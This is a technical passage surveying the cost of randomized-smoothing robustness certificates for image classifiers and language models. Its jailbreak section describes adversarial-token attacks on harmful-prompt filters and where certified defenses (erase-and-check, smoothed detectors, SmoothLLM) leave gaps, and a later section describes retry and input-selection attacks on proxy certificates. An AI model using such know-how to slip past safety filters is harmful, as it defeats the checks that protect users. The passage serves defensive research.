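The program can run the networks in an ensemble one after another on each batch, so activation memory doesn't grow, but all the weights have to fit. Five ResNet-50 networks take only 0.5 GB. Five language models with 8 billion weights each take about 80 GB at 2 bytes per weight, which fills a large accelerator. The program can instead load one network at a time and run it on all the noisy copies of the input. If the ensemble averages its members' scores before voting, the program has to store the running average for every copy, which takes 0.4 GB for 100,000 copies and 1,000 classes. It also has to reuse the random seed so that each member gets the same noise.

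Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel. For a street scene of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, or 2.1 million in total, storing the full output for 10,000 noisy copies takes 21 GB at one byte per pixel. Storing only a count for each of 19 classes at each pixel takes 159 MB at 4 bytes per count, regardless of the number of copies. Once the program has used a first sample to choose a candidate class for each pixel, it needs only one count per pixel, which takes 8.4 MB. The number of copies needed is a bigger problem than memory. To guarantee all the pixels at once with the same confidence, the auditor can divide the allowed failure rate by 2.1 million, which requires about 3.1 times as many copies for the same largest radius.

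Networks that output numbers, such as the distance to an obstacle, need a different procedure. Median smoothing returns the median output over the noisy copies. Let $q_s$ be the value that a share $s$ of the outputs do not exceed. By the argument used for votes, a change of ℓ2 length at most $r$ keeps the median between

$$q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}\quad\text{and}\quad q_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}.$$

For a radius of σ, the limits are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. With 10,000 copies and a failure rate of 0.001 for each limit, the program sorts the outputs and takes roughly the 1,470th and the 8,530th, which lie slightly outside the two percentiles to allow for sampling error. The certificate guarantees only that the output stays within this range.

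The program can't identify the outputs with those ranks until sampling ends, so the simplest approach is to store every output. Storing 10,000 outputs takes 40 KB if each is a single number, but 84 GB if the network estimates the distance at each of 2.1 million pixels. The program can keep these outputs in ordinary memory or on disk, or it can count each pixel's outputs in 256 bins as they arrive. The bins take 1.1 GB, and the certificate stays valid if the program rounds both limits outward to the edge of a bin. If the auditor fixes the acceptable range in advance, two counts per pixel are enough.

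An object detector can return different numbers of boxes for different noisy copies of an image, so the program has to put the boxes in a consistent order before it can compute the median position of each edge.

### The key-value cache of a language model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token and layer, the model computes vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use to look up earlier ones. While it generates an answer, it keeps them in a key-value cache. For one noisy copy, the cache takes

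$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head dimension}\times\text{bytes}\times\text{tokens}.$$

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2025, has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token needs 147,456 bytes of cache, so a 200-token prompt needs 29.5 MB. Holding the caches for 100,000 copies at once would take 2.9 TB. A batch of 1,000 takes 29.5 GB, plus 16.4 GB for the weights.

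If the model only has to label the prompt "harmful" or "safe", it can produce the label in a single pass and discard each layer's keys and values before computing the next layer. The keys and values then take up 0.8 MB per copy, less than the other activations.

Ordinary services save time by computing the cache for a shared beginning only once, but noise largely prevents this. From the second layer on, a token's keys and values depend on every token before it. If a copy changes the fifth token, its keys and values in these layers differ from those of the other copies from that token on, even where the text is identical. When the noise changes each token with probability β, the average number of unchanged tokens at the start is at most $(1-\beta)/\beta$, which is 9 for β = 0.1 and 3 for β = 0.25.

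Copies can still share the cache for any fixed instructions that come before the user's text. With 500 tokens of instructions and 200 tokens of user text, sharing reduces the cache from 103 MB to 29.5 MB per copy, plus 74 MB stored once for all copies. It also saves about 70% of the computation. Copies can't share the cache for fixed text after the user's text, because that cache depends on the noisy tokens.

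Processing one copy takes roughly two operations per weight per token, or 3.3 trillion operations for 200 tokens. An H100, a data-center accelerator, can sustain perhaps 400 trillion operations per second, so each copy takes about 8 milliseconds and 100,000 copies take about 14 minutes.

Batch size matters much less for reading prompts than for generating answers. Reading the weights from memory takes an H100 about 5 milliseconds. In that time, its arithmetic units could process about 300 tokens at full speed, so two 200-token prompts are enough to keep them busy. During generation, each copy adds only one token per step, so keeping the units busy takes about 300 copies, whose caches need at least 9 GB of memory.

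### Erase-and-check

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model comply with a request it should refuse. One common attack adds a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a filter against such additions without random noise. Its method, erase-and-check, removes up to $d$ tokens from the prompt in every possible way and runs a harmful-prompt filter on each result. It flags the prompt if the filter flags the original or any shortened version.

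If an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. If the filter flags the original, erase-and-check must also flag the altered prompt. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's ordinary accuracy on harmful prompts. This was 92% for a filter based on the language model Llama 2, and 100% on 120 test prompts for a trained version of DistilBERT, a much smaller model.

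The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If they must come at the end, $d+1$ checks are enough. If they can go anywhere in a prompt whose total length is $m$ tokens, the number is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}.$$

For a 100-token prompt and $d=3$, that is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Most tokens added | Checks for a 100-token prompt |
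|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, separately | 3 | 166,751 |
| Anywhere, separately | 6 | 1.27 billion |

Kumar and colleagues measured the running time on safe prompts with DistilBERT and one A100. When tokens could be added anywhere, the running time was 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Their prompts must have been short, because the sixfold rise from four tokens to six is about what 16-token prompts would produce, with 2,517 and 14,893 checks. At the same speed, the 166,751 checks for a 100-token prompt would take about five minutes. When the added tokens formed a single block of up to 30, the average running time was 0.30 seconds.

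Running many checks takes little extra memory, because the program only has to store whether any check has flagged the prompt. When it removes tokens only from the end, all the versions start with the same text. A filter that processes text from left to right, as Llama 2 does, could compute the cache for that text once and reuse it for every version. In DistilBERT, each token's representation also depends on later tokens, so the versions can't share a cache in this way.

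The program can stop at the first flagged version, so harmful prompts are often quick to process. Safe prompts need every check, so ordinary users wait longest and face more false alarms. If the checks were independent, keeping the chance of a false alarm below 10% over 166,751 checks would require each check to wrongly flag a safe text with probability below about 0.0000006. Real checks are not independent because the texts overlap. When the program removed tokens only from the end, both filters still labeled at least 97% of safe prompts correctly. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the program removed blocks from anywhere in the prompt.

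In one test with tokens added at the end of prompts, checking a random 30% of the versions took less than 0.03 seconds and caught more than 90% of attacked prompts. This faster method has no certificate, because it may skip the version the certificate depends on. The full method's certificate covers added tokens but not replaced ones or a rewritten request, and it guarantees only that the filter flags the prompt.

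### What smoothing certifies for language models

Smoothing can cover replaced tokens. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, instruct a language model to label prompts as harmful or safe, and run it on copies with random changes. In one version, the noise masks each token with probability β. If an attacker replaces $d$ tokens, the noise hides all of them in a share $\beta^d$ of the copies, and those copies look the same as before the attack. All the other copies may change their label. If a share $p$ of the copies were labeled harmful before the attack, the share afterwards is at least

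$$p-(1-\beta^d).$$

With β = 0.1 and $p=1$, this guarantees 10% for one replaced token, 1% for two and 0.01% for four. A majority vote would therefore certify nothing. Chen and colleagues instead flag a prompt if at least 0.0046% of its copies look harmful, or about one in 22,000. At that threshold, this noise level can certify at most four replaced tokens. When they raised the threshold to 10%, the average radius fell to zero for both masking and random token replacement.

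The experiments used a million copies per prompt for 50 harmful requests, at 99% confidence. With random replacements, the detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. A million copies of a 200-token prompt would take an 8-billion-weight model more than two hours on one H100. With masking, reducing the number of copies to 10,000 would lower the average radius from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens, according to a recalculation from the stored results of six configurations. The radius shrinks because fewer copies give a weaker lower bound on $p$. If the detector labels every copy of a prompt harmful, the bound falls from 0.9999954 to 0.99954, and the detector can certify three replaced tokens but no longer four.

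The low threshold makes the detector slow to run even without a certificate. If exactly 0.0046% of the copies look harmful, the detector needs about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one that does. The low threshold also makes false alarms more likely, since a safe prompt needs only a few harmful-looking copies to cross it. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using harmless prompts, but they say this does not give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate.

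A radius of two tokens is close to the useful maximum for these short requests because, by the researchers' annotation, replacing about three well-chosen tokens (words or word pieces) removes the harmful meaning on average. The gap is wider for longer texts. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the annotated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, while random replacement with β = 0.25 certified 6.62.

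In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide a random part of the user's text in each copy and train Llama-3-8B to classify what remains. They drew 100,000 copies, and all the certification experiments took about 450 GPU-hours on H100s. If these experiments covered only the 100 prompts of their main benchmark, that is 4.5 GPU-hours per prompt across all settings. They also report response times of around two seconds, but they don't say how many copies were used, so these times can't be used for planning.

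A more serious problem is that their program can issue certificates that the proof does not support. Let ρ be the share of copies that hide every token the attacker changed. The proof shows that the answer is safe if the leading class is ahead by more than $2(1-\rho)$, but the theorem and the program require a lead of only $1-2\rho$. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the leading class has 90% of the votes. Its lead of 0.8 exceeds 0.6, so the program issues a certificate. But the attacker can affect 80% of the copies, which could leave that class with only 10% of the votes. In the recommended setting, each copy shows 70% of the user's tokens, so one changed token appears in 70% of the copies. The proof would then require a lead of 1.4, which is impossible, so the radii reported for that setting do not follow from it.

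SmoothLLM, an earlier defense that randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt, needs far fewer copies because it assumes more about the attack. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters have changed. Tests showed that success rates instead decline gradually, so the paper assumes only that the attack fails with at least a given probability after $k$ changes. If the attack fails on each copy with 80% probability, a majority vote over 11 copies stops it about 99% of the time. This guarantee covers only attacks that behave as assumed, and a new attack may not.

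*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to models that take both an image and text, adding Gaussian noise only to the image. A second language model judges whether each answer is harmful, and the judgments serve as votes. The ordinary ℓ2 certificate then applies to the two models together, but it covers only changes to the image. Each vote requires generating a complete answer and judging it, although Seferis and colleagues argue that far fewer votes are enough.

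The same method can group answers by meaning instead of by harm. The program keeps one example of each distinct answer, and the judge compares every new answer with those examples. For 1,000 copies, this takes 999 comparisons if all the answers agree and 499,500 if no two agree. In the second case, the program also has to store all 1,000 answers.

### Throughput, batch size and sample count

A service that runs n copies of each query can handle only 1/n as many queries per accelerator. The table uses the earlier estimates of 1.2 milliseconds per copy for ResNet-50 on Cohen and colleagues' hardware and 8.2 milliseconds per copy for Qwen3-8B on an H100, with 200-token prompts and one-token answers.

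| Copies per query | ResNet-50 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 830 per second | 120 per second |
| 100 | 8 per second | 1.2 per second |
| 10,000 | 5 per minute | 44 per hour |
| 100,000 | 30 per hour | 4 per hour |

These rates assume full batches. An operator who draws only 100 copies per query can fill a batch with copies from several queries, as long as the program counts each query's votes separately.

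Queries also have to wait for one another. If they arrive at random and keep an accelerator busy 80% of the time, the average query waits for twice its own processing time, so a certificate that takes 12 seconds to compute arrives after 36 seconds on average. A service with a deadline therefore needs spare capacity, and the average query rate alone is not enough to determine how much.

The batch size and the number of copies follow from a few measurements:

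1. Measure the memory per copy and calculate the largest batch that fits, $(M-W-S)/a$, where $M$ is the accelerator's memory minus a safety margin.
2. Time several batch sizes up to that limit, and choose the smallest one whose time per copy is within about 10% of the best.
3. Divide the time available by the time per copy, and multiply by the number of accelerators. This gives the largest possible $n$.
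4. Compare it with the number of copies that the target radius requires.

If ResNet-50 runs on a 24 GB card with 2 GB kept free, about 2,200 noisy copies fit in a batch, but 400 are enough for nearly full speed. With a one-second deadline, the card can process about 800 copies, using 100 to choose the class and 700 to certify it. Even if all 700 agree, the certified radius is at most 2.3σ at a failure rate of 0.001. A radius of 3σ needs 5,100 copies, which takes seven such cards or a deadline of more than six seconds.

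If neither is possible, the service can answer from 100 copies and compute the certificate afterwards. A delayed certificate is enough for an audit record but too late for a service that must withhold answers it cannot certify.

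## Reducing the number of samples

The standard procedure draws the same number of noisy copies for every input, although many inputs need far fewer. Some methods draw fewer copies and still guarantee that, for each input, the chance of a false certificate is at most a chosen α, usually 0.001. Others guarantee this only on average over many inputs. They can reduce certification to a single forward pass, but their weaker guarantee matters most when an attacker chooses the inputs.

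### Testing one radius in stages

Many audits only check whether a certificate holds at one radius $r$ chosen in advance. It does if the leading class's probability $p$ under noise is above $\Phi(r/\sigma)$, which is 0.841 for $r=\sigma$. If the classifier assigns 99% of noisy copies to that class, 100 samples are usually enough to show that $p$ is above this threshold, and drawing 100,000 only estimates $p$ more precisely than the audit requires.

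*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) samples in stages and draws more samples only for inputs whose certification is still undecided. For radii fixed in advance, this reduced the average certification time by a factor of up to 55.

Each stage is another chance to issue a false certificate, so the stages have to share the allowed failure rate. Suppose an auditor tests a radius of σ in three stages of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 fresh votes, and gives each stage a third of α = 0.001. The first stage then certifies any input that gets at least 96 of its 100 votes, and an input with $p=0.99$ passes more than 99% of the time. The program can drop an input that gets only 60 votes, because refusing to certify never produces a false certificate. If the first stage settles 70% of inputs and the second another 20%, the average is

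$$100+0.3\times1{,}000+0.1\times10{,}000=1{,}400\text{ votes},$$

about a seventh of a fixed budget of 10,000.

Horváth and colleagues needed the saving because their base classifiers are ensembles, which average the scores of several networks and so multiply the cost of every vote. Averaging makes the scores vary less under noise. If ζ is the correlation between the members' responses to noise, an ensemble of $k$ networks has

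$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

times the variance of a single one. For five networks and ζ = 0.5, that is 0.6. If the gap between the top two scores is roughly normally distributed, a $p$ of 0.90 rises to about 0.95, and the largest radius that unlimited sampling could certify rises from 1.28σ to 1.65σ. More votes from a single network cannot achieve this. In their experiments, ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than their best member's. To save passes, they run the whole ensemble only on noisy copies where a fixed subset of its members disagree. The certificate then covers the classifier that this rule defines.

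### Stopping at any time

A confidence sequence is a set of bounds that all hold at once with probability $1-\alpha$, so the program can check its bound after every vote, which an ordinary confidence bound does not allow. Voracek (2024) applied such sequences to smoothing in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*.

One method works like a series of bets against the claim that $p$ is at most 0.841. The program starts with a stake of 1 and bets as if $p$ were, for example, 0.95. Each vote for the leading class multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.841 = 1.13, and each other vote multiplies it by 0.05/0.159 = 0.31. If $p$ really is 0.841 or less, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand. The program can therefore issue a certificate with α = 0.001 as soon as the stake reaches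 1,000. It may change the bet as votes come in, as long as it fixes each bet before seeing the vote.

If the true $p$ is 0.95, the logarithm of the stake grows by 0.058 per vote on average, so reaching 1,000 takes about

$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{0.058}\approx120\text{ votes}.$$

If $p$ is 0.85, barely above the threshold, it takes about 24,000 samples even with the best bet. The average saving therefore depends on how many inputs lie near the chosen radius. It also depends on the batch size, since a program that runs 400 copies of an input at a time cannot stop after 120.

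Lin and colleagues timed Voracek's method on networks trained with noise. It took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for standard smoothing, and 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5. The two methods' certified accuracy on ImageNet differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at every radius they tested. Voracek's method is the best default for testing a fixed radius because it is about five to eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

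Park and colleagues compare their method with a rule, inspired by Voracek's, that checks after each tenth of the budget whether more votes would help. When the rule stops sampling, they apply the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound to the votes drawn so far. That bound requires a sample size fixed in advance, so their version of the rule lacks the guarantee of a confidence sequence.

### Giving up some of the radius

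An auditor who wants the radius rather than a yes or no can use fewer samples by accepting a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples typically reduces the radius by about 20% at the same confidence. The reduction varies between inputs. Cutting the votes from 100,000 to 1,000 reduces the typical radius by 12% when 92.1% of the votes agree, and by 35% when all of them agree.

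*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets the number of votes separately for each input. A small pilot sample gives a rough range for $p$, and the program then looks up the smallest sample size that keeps the loss of radius within a chosen limit. For an input with $p=0.9$, 10,000 votes typically certify a radius of 1.23σ. If the auditor accepts a radius 5% smaller, about 1,900 votes are enough. With the same 5% loss, an input on which every copy agrees needs about 5,800 votes, because only the number of votes limits its radius. The ordinary bound remains valid if the program fixes the number of votes after the pilot and then draws fresh ones.

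Park and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on CIFAR-10 with a maximum of 10,000 votes. The rule used an average of 5,883 votes when they allowed a 1% loss of radius and 2,373 when they allowed 5%. The saving depends mostly on how much radius the auditor is willing to lose. Lin and colleagues timed the method of Chen, Li and colleagues at 109.9 seconds per ImageNet image, only 11% less than standard smoothing.

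### Reusing certificates after a model changes

Compressing a network invalidates its certificates, but *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) shows how to reuse part of the original certification. If the old network predicts the leading class on noisy copies of the input with probability at least $p$, and the new network disagrees with it on those copies with probability $d$, then the new network predicts that class with probability at least $p-d$. When disagreements are rare, a small sample is enough to show that $d$ is small.

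Suppose 100,000 noisy copies gave a lower bound of 0.918 for the old network, and the two networks agree on all of 1,000 fresh copies. At α = 0.001, $d$ is at most 0.007, so the new network's probability is at least 0.911, which certifies a radius of 1.35σ. Sampling the new network directly on 1,000 copies would typically certify 1.23σ. The total failure rate is 0.002 because both bounds have to hold. If the networks disagreed on 30 copies, the reused certificate would shrink to about 1.1σ, and direct sampling would be better. The method therefore suits light compression and small updates. It needs two passes per copy unless the auditor stored the old network's outputs and the random seeds.

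### Training a network to predict the votes

RRISE, which Park and colleagues introduced in June 2026, eliminates sampling at query time. They classify 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and record the share of votes for each class, then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict those shares from the clean image. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and in the main experiments they retrain only its final layer.

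The surrogate can overestimate the leading class's share, so they subtract a safety margin found by conformal calibration. This technique measures errors on held-out inputs and uses a high quantile of them as the margin for new inputs. For each held-out image, they compute how far the surrogate's top probability $q$ exceeds a sampled lower bound on the true share. With 1,000 held-out images and a total failure level of 25%, the margin δ is the 752nd smallest of these differences. A new input then gets the radius

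$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q-\delta),$$

provided that $q-\delta$ is above ½. For a new input drawn from the same distribution as the held-out images, $q-\delta$ exceeds the true share with probability at most 25%.

Park and colleagues use that failure level in their main comparison, where they report certified accuracies within 0.19 to 0.84 percentage points of those from sampling on four datasets. The level applies to all inputs taken together, so if a third of them receive certificates, a 25% failure level would allow three quarters of those certificates to be false.

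Sampling can reach a much lower failure level with few extra samples, but the surrogate needs a much larger margin δ to do so. On CIFAR-10, δ is 0.02 at a failure level of 25% and 0.40 at 1%. With σ = 0.25, an input with $q=0.95$ gets a radius of 0.37 at the 25% level and 0.03 at the 1% level.

Park and colleagues report the same certified accuracy at every failure level, which their definition rules out. At 1%, the margin on CIFAR-100 is 0.76, so $q-\delta$ cannot exceed 0.24 and the method cannot certify any image. The reported figure apparently counts correct answers whether or not they are certified. Other figures in the paper give the true value for two of the datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 1%, 65.26% of images have a calibrated probability between 0.5 and 0.75, and the surrogate classifies 84.12% of those correctly. No image can score above 0.60, so the certified accuracy is the product of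 these two percentages, 54.9%.

| Dataset | Margin at 25% | Margin at 1% | Reported certified accuracy | Actual value at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 | 0.28 | 87.4% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 70.3% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 33.9% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.66 | 27.4% | 0% |

The small gaps in the main comparison are therefore good evidence that the surrogate predicts the right class about as often as sampling does, but weak evidence about how many inputs the surrogate certifies.

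Preparing the surrogate for CIFAR-10 takes 500 million passes before the first query, because each of the 50,000 training images is copied 10,000 times. Each query then saves about 10,000 passes, so the method breaks even after about 50,000 queries. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, and the method breaks even there after about 100,000 queries. Compared with the two adaptive sampling rules, the method breaks even after about 165,000 to 425,000 queries. Park and colleagues count each training step as three passes, although it processes a batch of 512 images. Correcting this raises the 50,000 and 100,000 figures by about 4% to 6%.

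Much less upfront computation might be enough, since reducing the copies per training image from 10,000 to 500 barely changed the CIFAR-10 results. With 500 copies, the break-even point would fall to roughly 6,000 queries, counting the training correction and the sampling for calibration.

In *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta had already trained a surrogate on recorded votes, but without a calibration step, so its radii had no guarantee. They repeated the sampling 50 times on each of 50 images to check whether one round of 100,000 copies gives reliable training data. For the noisiest setting, they report a variance of 4.4% of the sample size, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 66 votes in 100,000. The recorded votes are therefore very accurate, and any large error comes from the surrogate's predictions.

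Park and colleagues added their own calibration to this earlier method. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the method needed margins of 0.98 and 0.65 and could certify nothing. They attribute this to its training objective, but its random starting weights matter at least as much. Starting the earlier surrogate from the base classifier lowers its margins to 0.42 and 0.23. Starting RRISE from random weights raises its margins to 0.73 and 0.57, and it too certifies nothing. Anyone who trains a surrogate should start from the base classifier and check the margin before the accuracy.

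### Calculating the votes from one pass

Laplace-bridged smoothing, which Lin and colleagues proposed in April 2026, replaces the votes with a calculation:

1. Run the network once and compute how its last hidden layer responds to very small changes in the input.
2. Treat that response as linear, which makes the class scores under noise approximately normally distributed. Add an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
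3. Replace the normal distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from it, count how often the leading class comes first, and convert the count into a radius in the usual way.

These samples take very little time to draw because none requires a forward pass. Compared with direct sampling, the time per image fell by a factor of 14 on CIFAR-10, to 0.7 seconds, and by a factor of 11 on ImageNet, to 10.8 seconds. For a small network on a Raspberry Pi 4, it fell by a factor of 494, to 1.4 seconds.

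The accompanying theorem bounds the difference between the normal and Dirichlet descriptions when the scores vary little, but it doesn't bound the error from treating the network as linear, which is the larger concern. The linear approximation is accurate for small changes to the input, but noise of σ = 0.5 on an ImageNet image has a typical Euclidean length of 194.

The linear approximation can produce a false certificate. Suppose a network with a single input returns A with a constant, large score when the input is between −0.1 and 0.1, and B everywhere else. The score is flat at 0, so the linear approximation predicts that noise has no effect there and nearly every copy gets A. But with σ = 0.5, only 16% of the copies fall between −0.1 and 0.1, so the smoothed classifier returns B and the certificate for A is false.

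The large gap between this method and direct sampling on ImageNet also appears on CIFAR-10. For networks trained without noise, certified accuracy at radius zero is 85.4% with this method and 8.4% with direct sampling. The method is useful for deciding which inputs to sample first, but its output is not a certificate for the smoothed classifier.

### Certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues explicitly weaken the guarantee. Their proxy certificates, from November 2026, use one noisy pass to decide whether to approve an answer. The guarantee limits the false-approval rate, usually to 5%. This rate is the share of all inputs for which an attacker has changed the answer and the proxy still approves it.

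Calibration runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabeled inputs. It also runs the network on one noisy copy of each input and records the score for the predicted class. The proxy approves an input if this score is above a threshold λ. An approval is false if the full certificate rejected the input, so λ has to be high enough that few rejected inputs pass.

An attacker can raise the chance of approval by shifting the input. The argument behind the ordinary smoothing radius limits this effect, so the calibration uses a stricter level than the tolerance τ:

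$$\tau_r=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

For τ = 5%, σ = 0.5 and $r=0.25$, the stricter level is 1.6%. With $n$ calibration inputs, of which $k$ are rejected by the full certificate but score above λ, the rule is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\tau_r.$$

If the proxy wrongly approves at most 1.6% of clean inputs on average, no attack within the radius can raise that average above 5%. To meet the 1.6% limit with 500 calibration inputs, λ must be set so that the proxy wrongly approves at most seven of them. The rule needs at least 62 calibration inputs at this radius and 244 at a radius of 0.5, and with fewer it approves nothing.

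Each live query then takes the 51 passes counted in the first section, 50 of them to choose the answer. Calibration on 500 inputs takes about a million passes, and the service saves that many after roughly 500 queries. The service can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5.

| Radius | Certified by sampling | Approved by the proxy | Passes per query if rejected inputs get the full certificate |
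|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1,042 |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 1,512 |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | Calibration failed | – |

Standard sampling takes 2,000 passes at every radius in this test, so the combined method saves little at larger radii. At radius 0.14, the combined method approves 72.35% of inputs, 2.29 points more than sampling certifies. This is not an improvement, because the extra 2.29 points are the approvals that the full certificate does not support.

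More extensive calibration helps at larger radii. With a vision transformer and 20,000 noisy copies per calibration input, the proxy approved 38.9% of images at radius 0.75, where the basic version again approved none and sampling certified 59.8%. On a news classification task, the basic proxy approved 70.7% of texts against one inserted token, compared with 89.3% for the full certificate. Against five inserted tokens, the figures were 4.5% and 14.6%.

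### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that a guarantee averaged over inputs resembling the calibration set is still useful against attackers, who choose inputs that do not resemble it. Only the clean input has to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The guarantee still holds if an attacker who knows the network's weights moves that input anywhere within the radius, because the adjusted level $\tau_r$ already allows for the worst such move. When they attacked CIFAR-10 images, the average false-approval rate stayed below 2% at every radius tested, and the limit was 5%.

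This answers the objection for an attacker who intercepts ordinary inputs and alters them slightly, but not for one who also chooses which clean inputs to submit, a case Zargarbashi and colleagues exclude by assumption. That case matters because the risk varies between classes. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, the full certificate failed to support about 6% of all approvals but 12% of those for cats and deer, so an attacker who submits only pictures of deer faces a weaker defense than the average implies. Calibrating each class separately would help, but it takes more data, and the risk would still vary within a class.

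The proxy is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. It draws new noise for every query, so an altered input that has a 5% chance of approval is more likely than not to get through within 14 attempts. A service should limit retries, including retries with slightly different inputs. Standard smoothing has the same weakness in principle, but at α = 0.001 an attacker needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of success.

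RRISE has less protection because its calibration covers only the input that the surrogate receives. An altered input no longer comes from the calibration distribution, and an attacker can search for one on which the surrogate is wrong with high confidence. A valid certificate for the clean input does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer nearby, and the service returns the surrogate's answer. Park and colleagues recommend monitoring and recalibrating if the input distribution changes, which helps with gradual drift but not with an attack on a single query.

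Average guarantees still suit some tasks. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using them to audit large datasets, monitor robustness over time, process content in bulk, and decide which queries need a full certificate. For the last task, it is safer to reverse their arrangement and sample only the inputs that the proxy approves, because every certificate then comes from fresh votes and keeps its guarantee for each input. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, this would take about 1,145 passes per query instead of 2,000 and certify about 54% of inputs instead of 70%.

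### Choosing a method

The required guarantee rules out the most options, so it should come first, followed by the deadline and the number of queries.

| Situation | Method | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|
| Each input needs a guarantee at one fixed radius | Confidence sequence or staged sampling | About 100 to tens of thousands |
| Each input needs its own radius | Input-specific budget, or a smaller fixed one | About 1,000 to 10,000 |
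| A certified model has changed slightly | Reuse of earlier certificates | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Attackers alter ordinary inputs, the deadline is short, and a small average error is acceptable | Proxy certificate | 51 |
| Nobody is attacking, there are more than about 50,000 queries, and a high failure level is acceptable | Calibrated surrogate | 1 |

An auditor who only wants a model's certified accuracy rarely needs a surrogate. Certifying 1,000 random images with 10,000 votes each takes 10 million passes. The resulting estimate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, using the normal approximation. Preparing the CIFAR-10 surrogate takes 50 times as many passes.

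The operator of a live service facing attackers usually has to choose between a confidence sequence and a proxy certificate. With the one-second deadline from the previous section, a ResNet-50 service on one card has 700 votes left after choosing the answer. At a radius of σ, a confidence sequence limited to those 700 votes typically certifies inputs with $p$ above about 0.89, and the service declines the rest. A fixed sample of 700 lowers this limit slightly, to about 0.88, but uses all 700 votes on every input. The confidence sequence finishes an input with $p=0.95$ after about 120 votes, which frees the card for the next query. If the deadline allows only 100 passes in total, too few votes remain to certify most inputs this way, and the operator has to add accelerators, reduce the radius or accept the proxy's average guarantee.

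## How input size changes the guarantee

A larger image increases the computation in each forward pass and can also weaken the certificate. A convolutional network's arithmetic grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so ResNet-50 needs about 21 times as much computation for a 1,024-by-1,024 image as for a 224-by-224 one. The number of noisy copies stays the same, because it depends only on the vote share, the ratio of radius to noise and the failure rate. A certificate that took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds would therefore take about 38 minutes at the larger size.

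Whether the guarantee also weakens depends on the norm and on how much noise the task can tolerate.

### From an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius $R$, but many security requirements limit the change to each color value, which is an ℓ∞ radius. If an attacker changes each of $d$ values by at most $\epsilon$, the Euclidean length of the change is at most $\epsilon\sqrt d$. The certificate therefore covers the ℓ∞ radius

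$$r_\infty=\frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

| Color image | Number of values $d$ | ℓ∞ radius if $R=1$ | $R$ needed for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 4.6/255 | 1.7 |
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 |
| 1,024 by 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 0.14/255 | 55.6 |

More sampling cannot make up the difference. The usual ℓ∞ benchmark of 8/255 requires a radius of $R=12.2$ on a 224-by-224 image. With σ = 1, that would take about $3\times10^{34}$ noisy copies, even if the classifier gave them all the same label. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the difference between a black pixel and a white one.

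### What the impossibility results prove

Three papers from 2020 show that the dependence on $\sqrt d$ is very hard to avoid for ℓ∞, although Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds of noise might work as well for other norms as Gaussian noise does for ℓ2.

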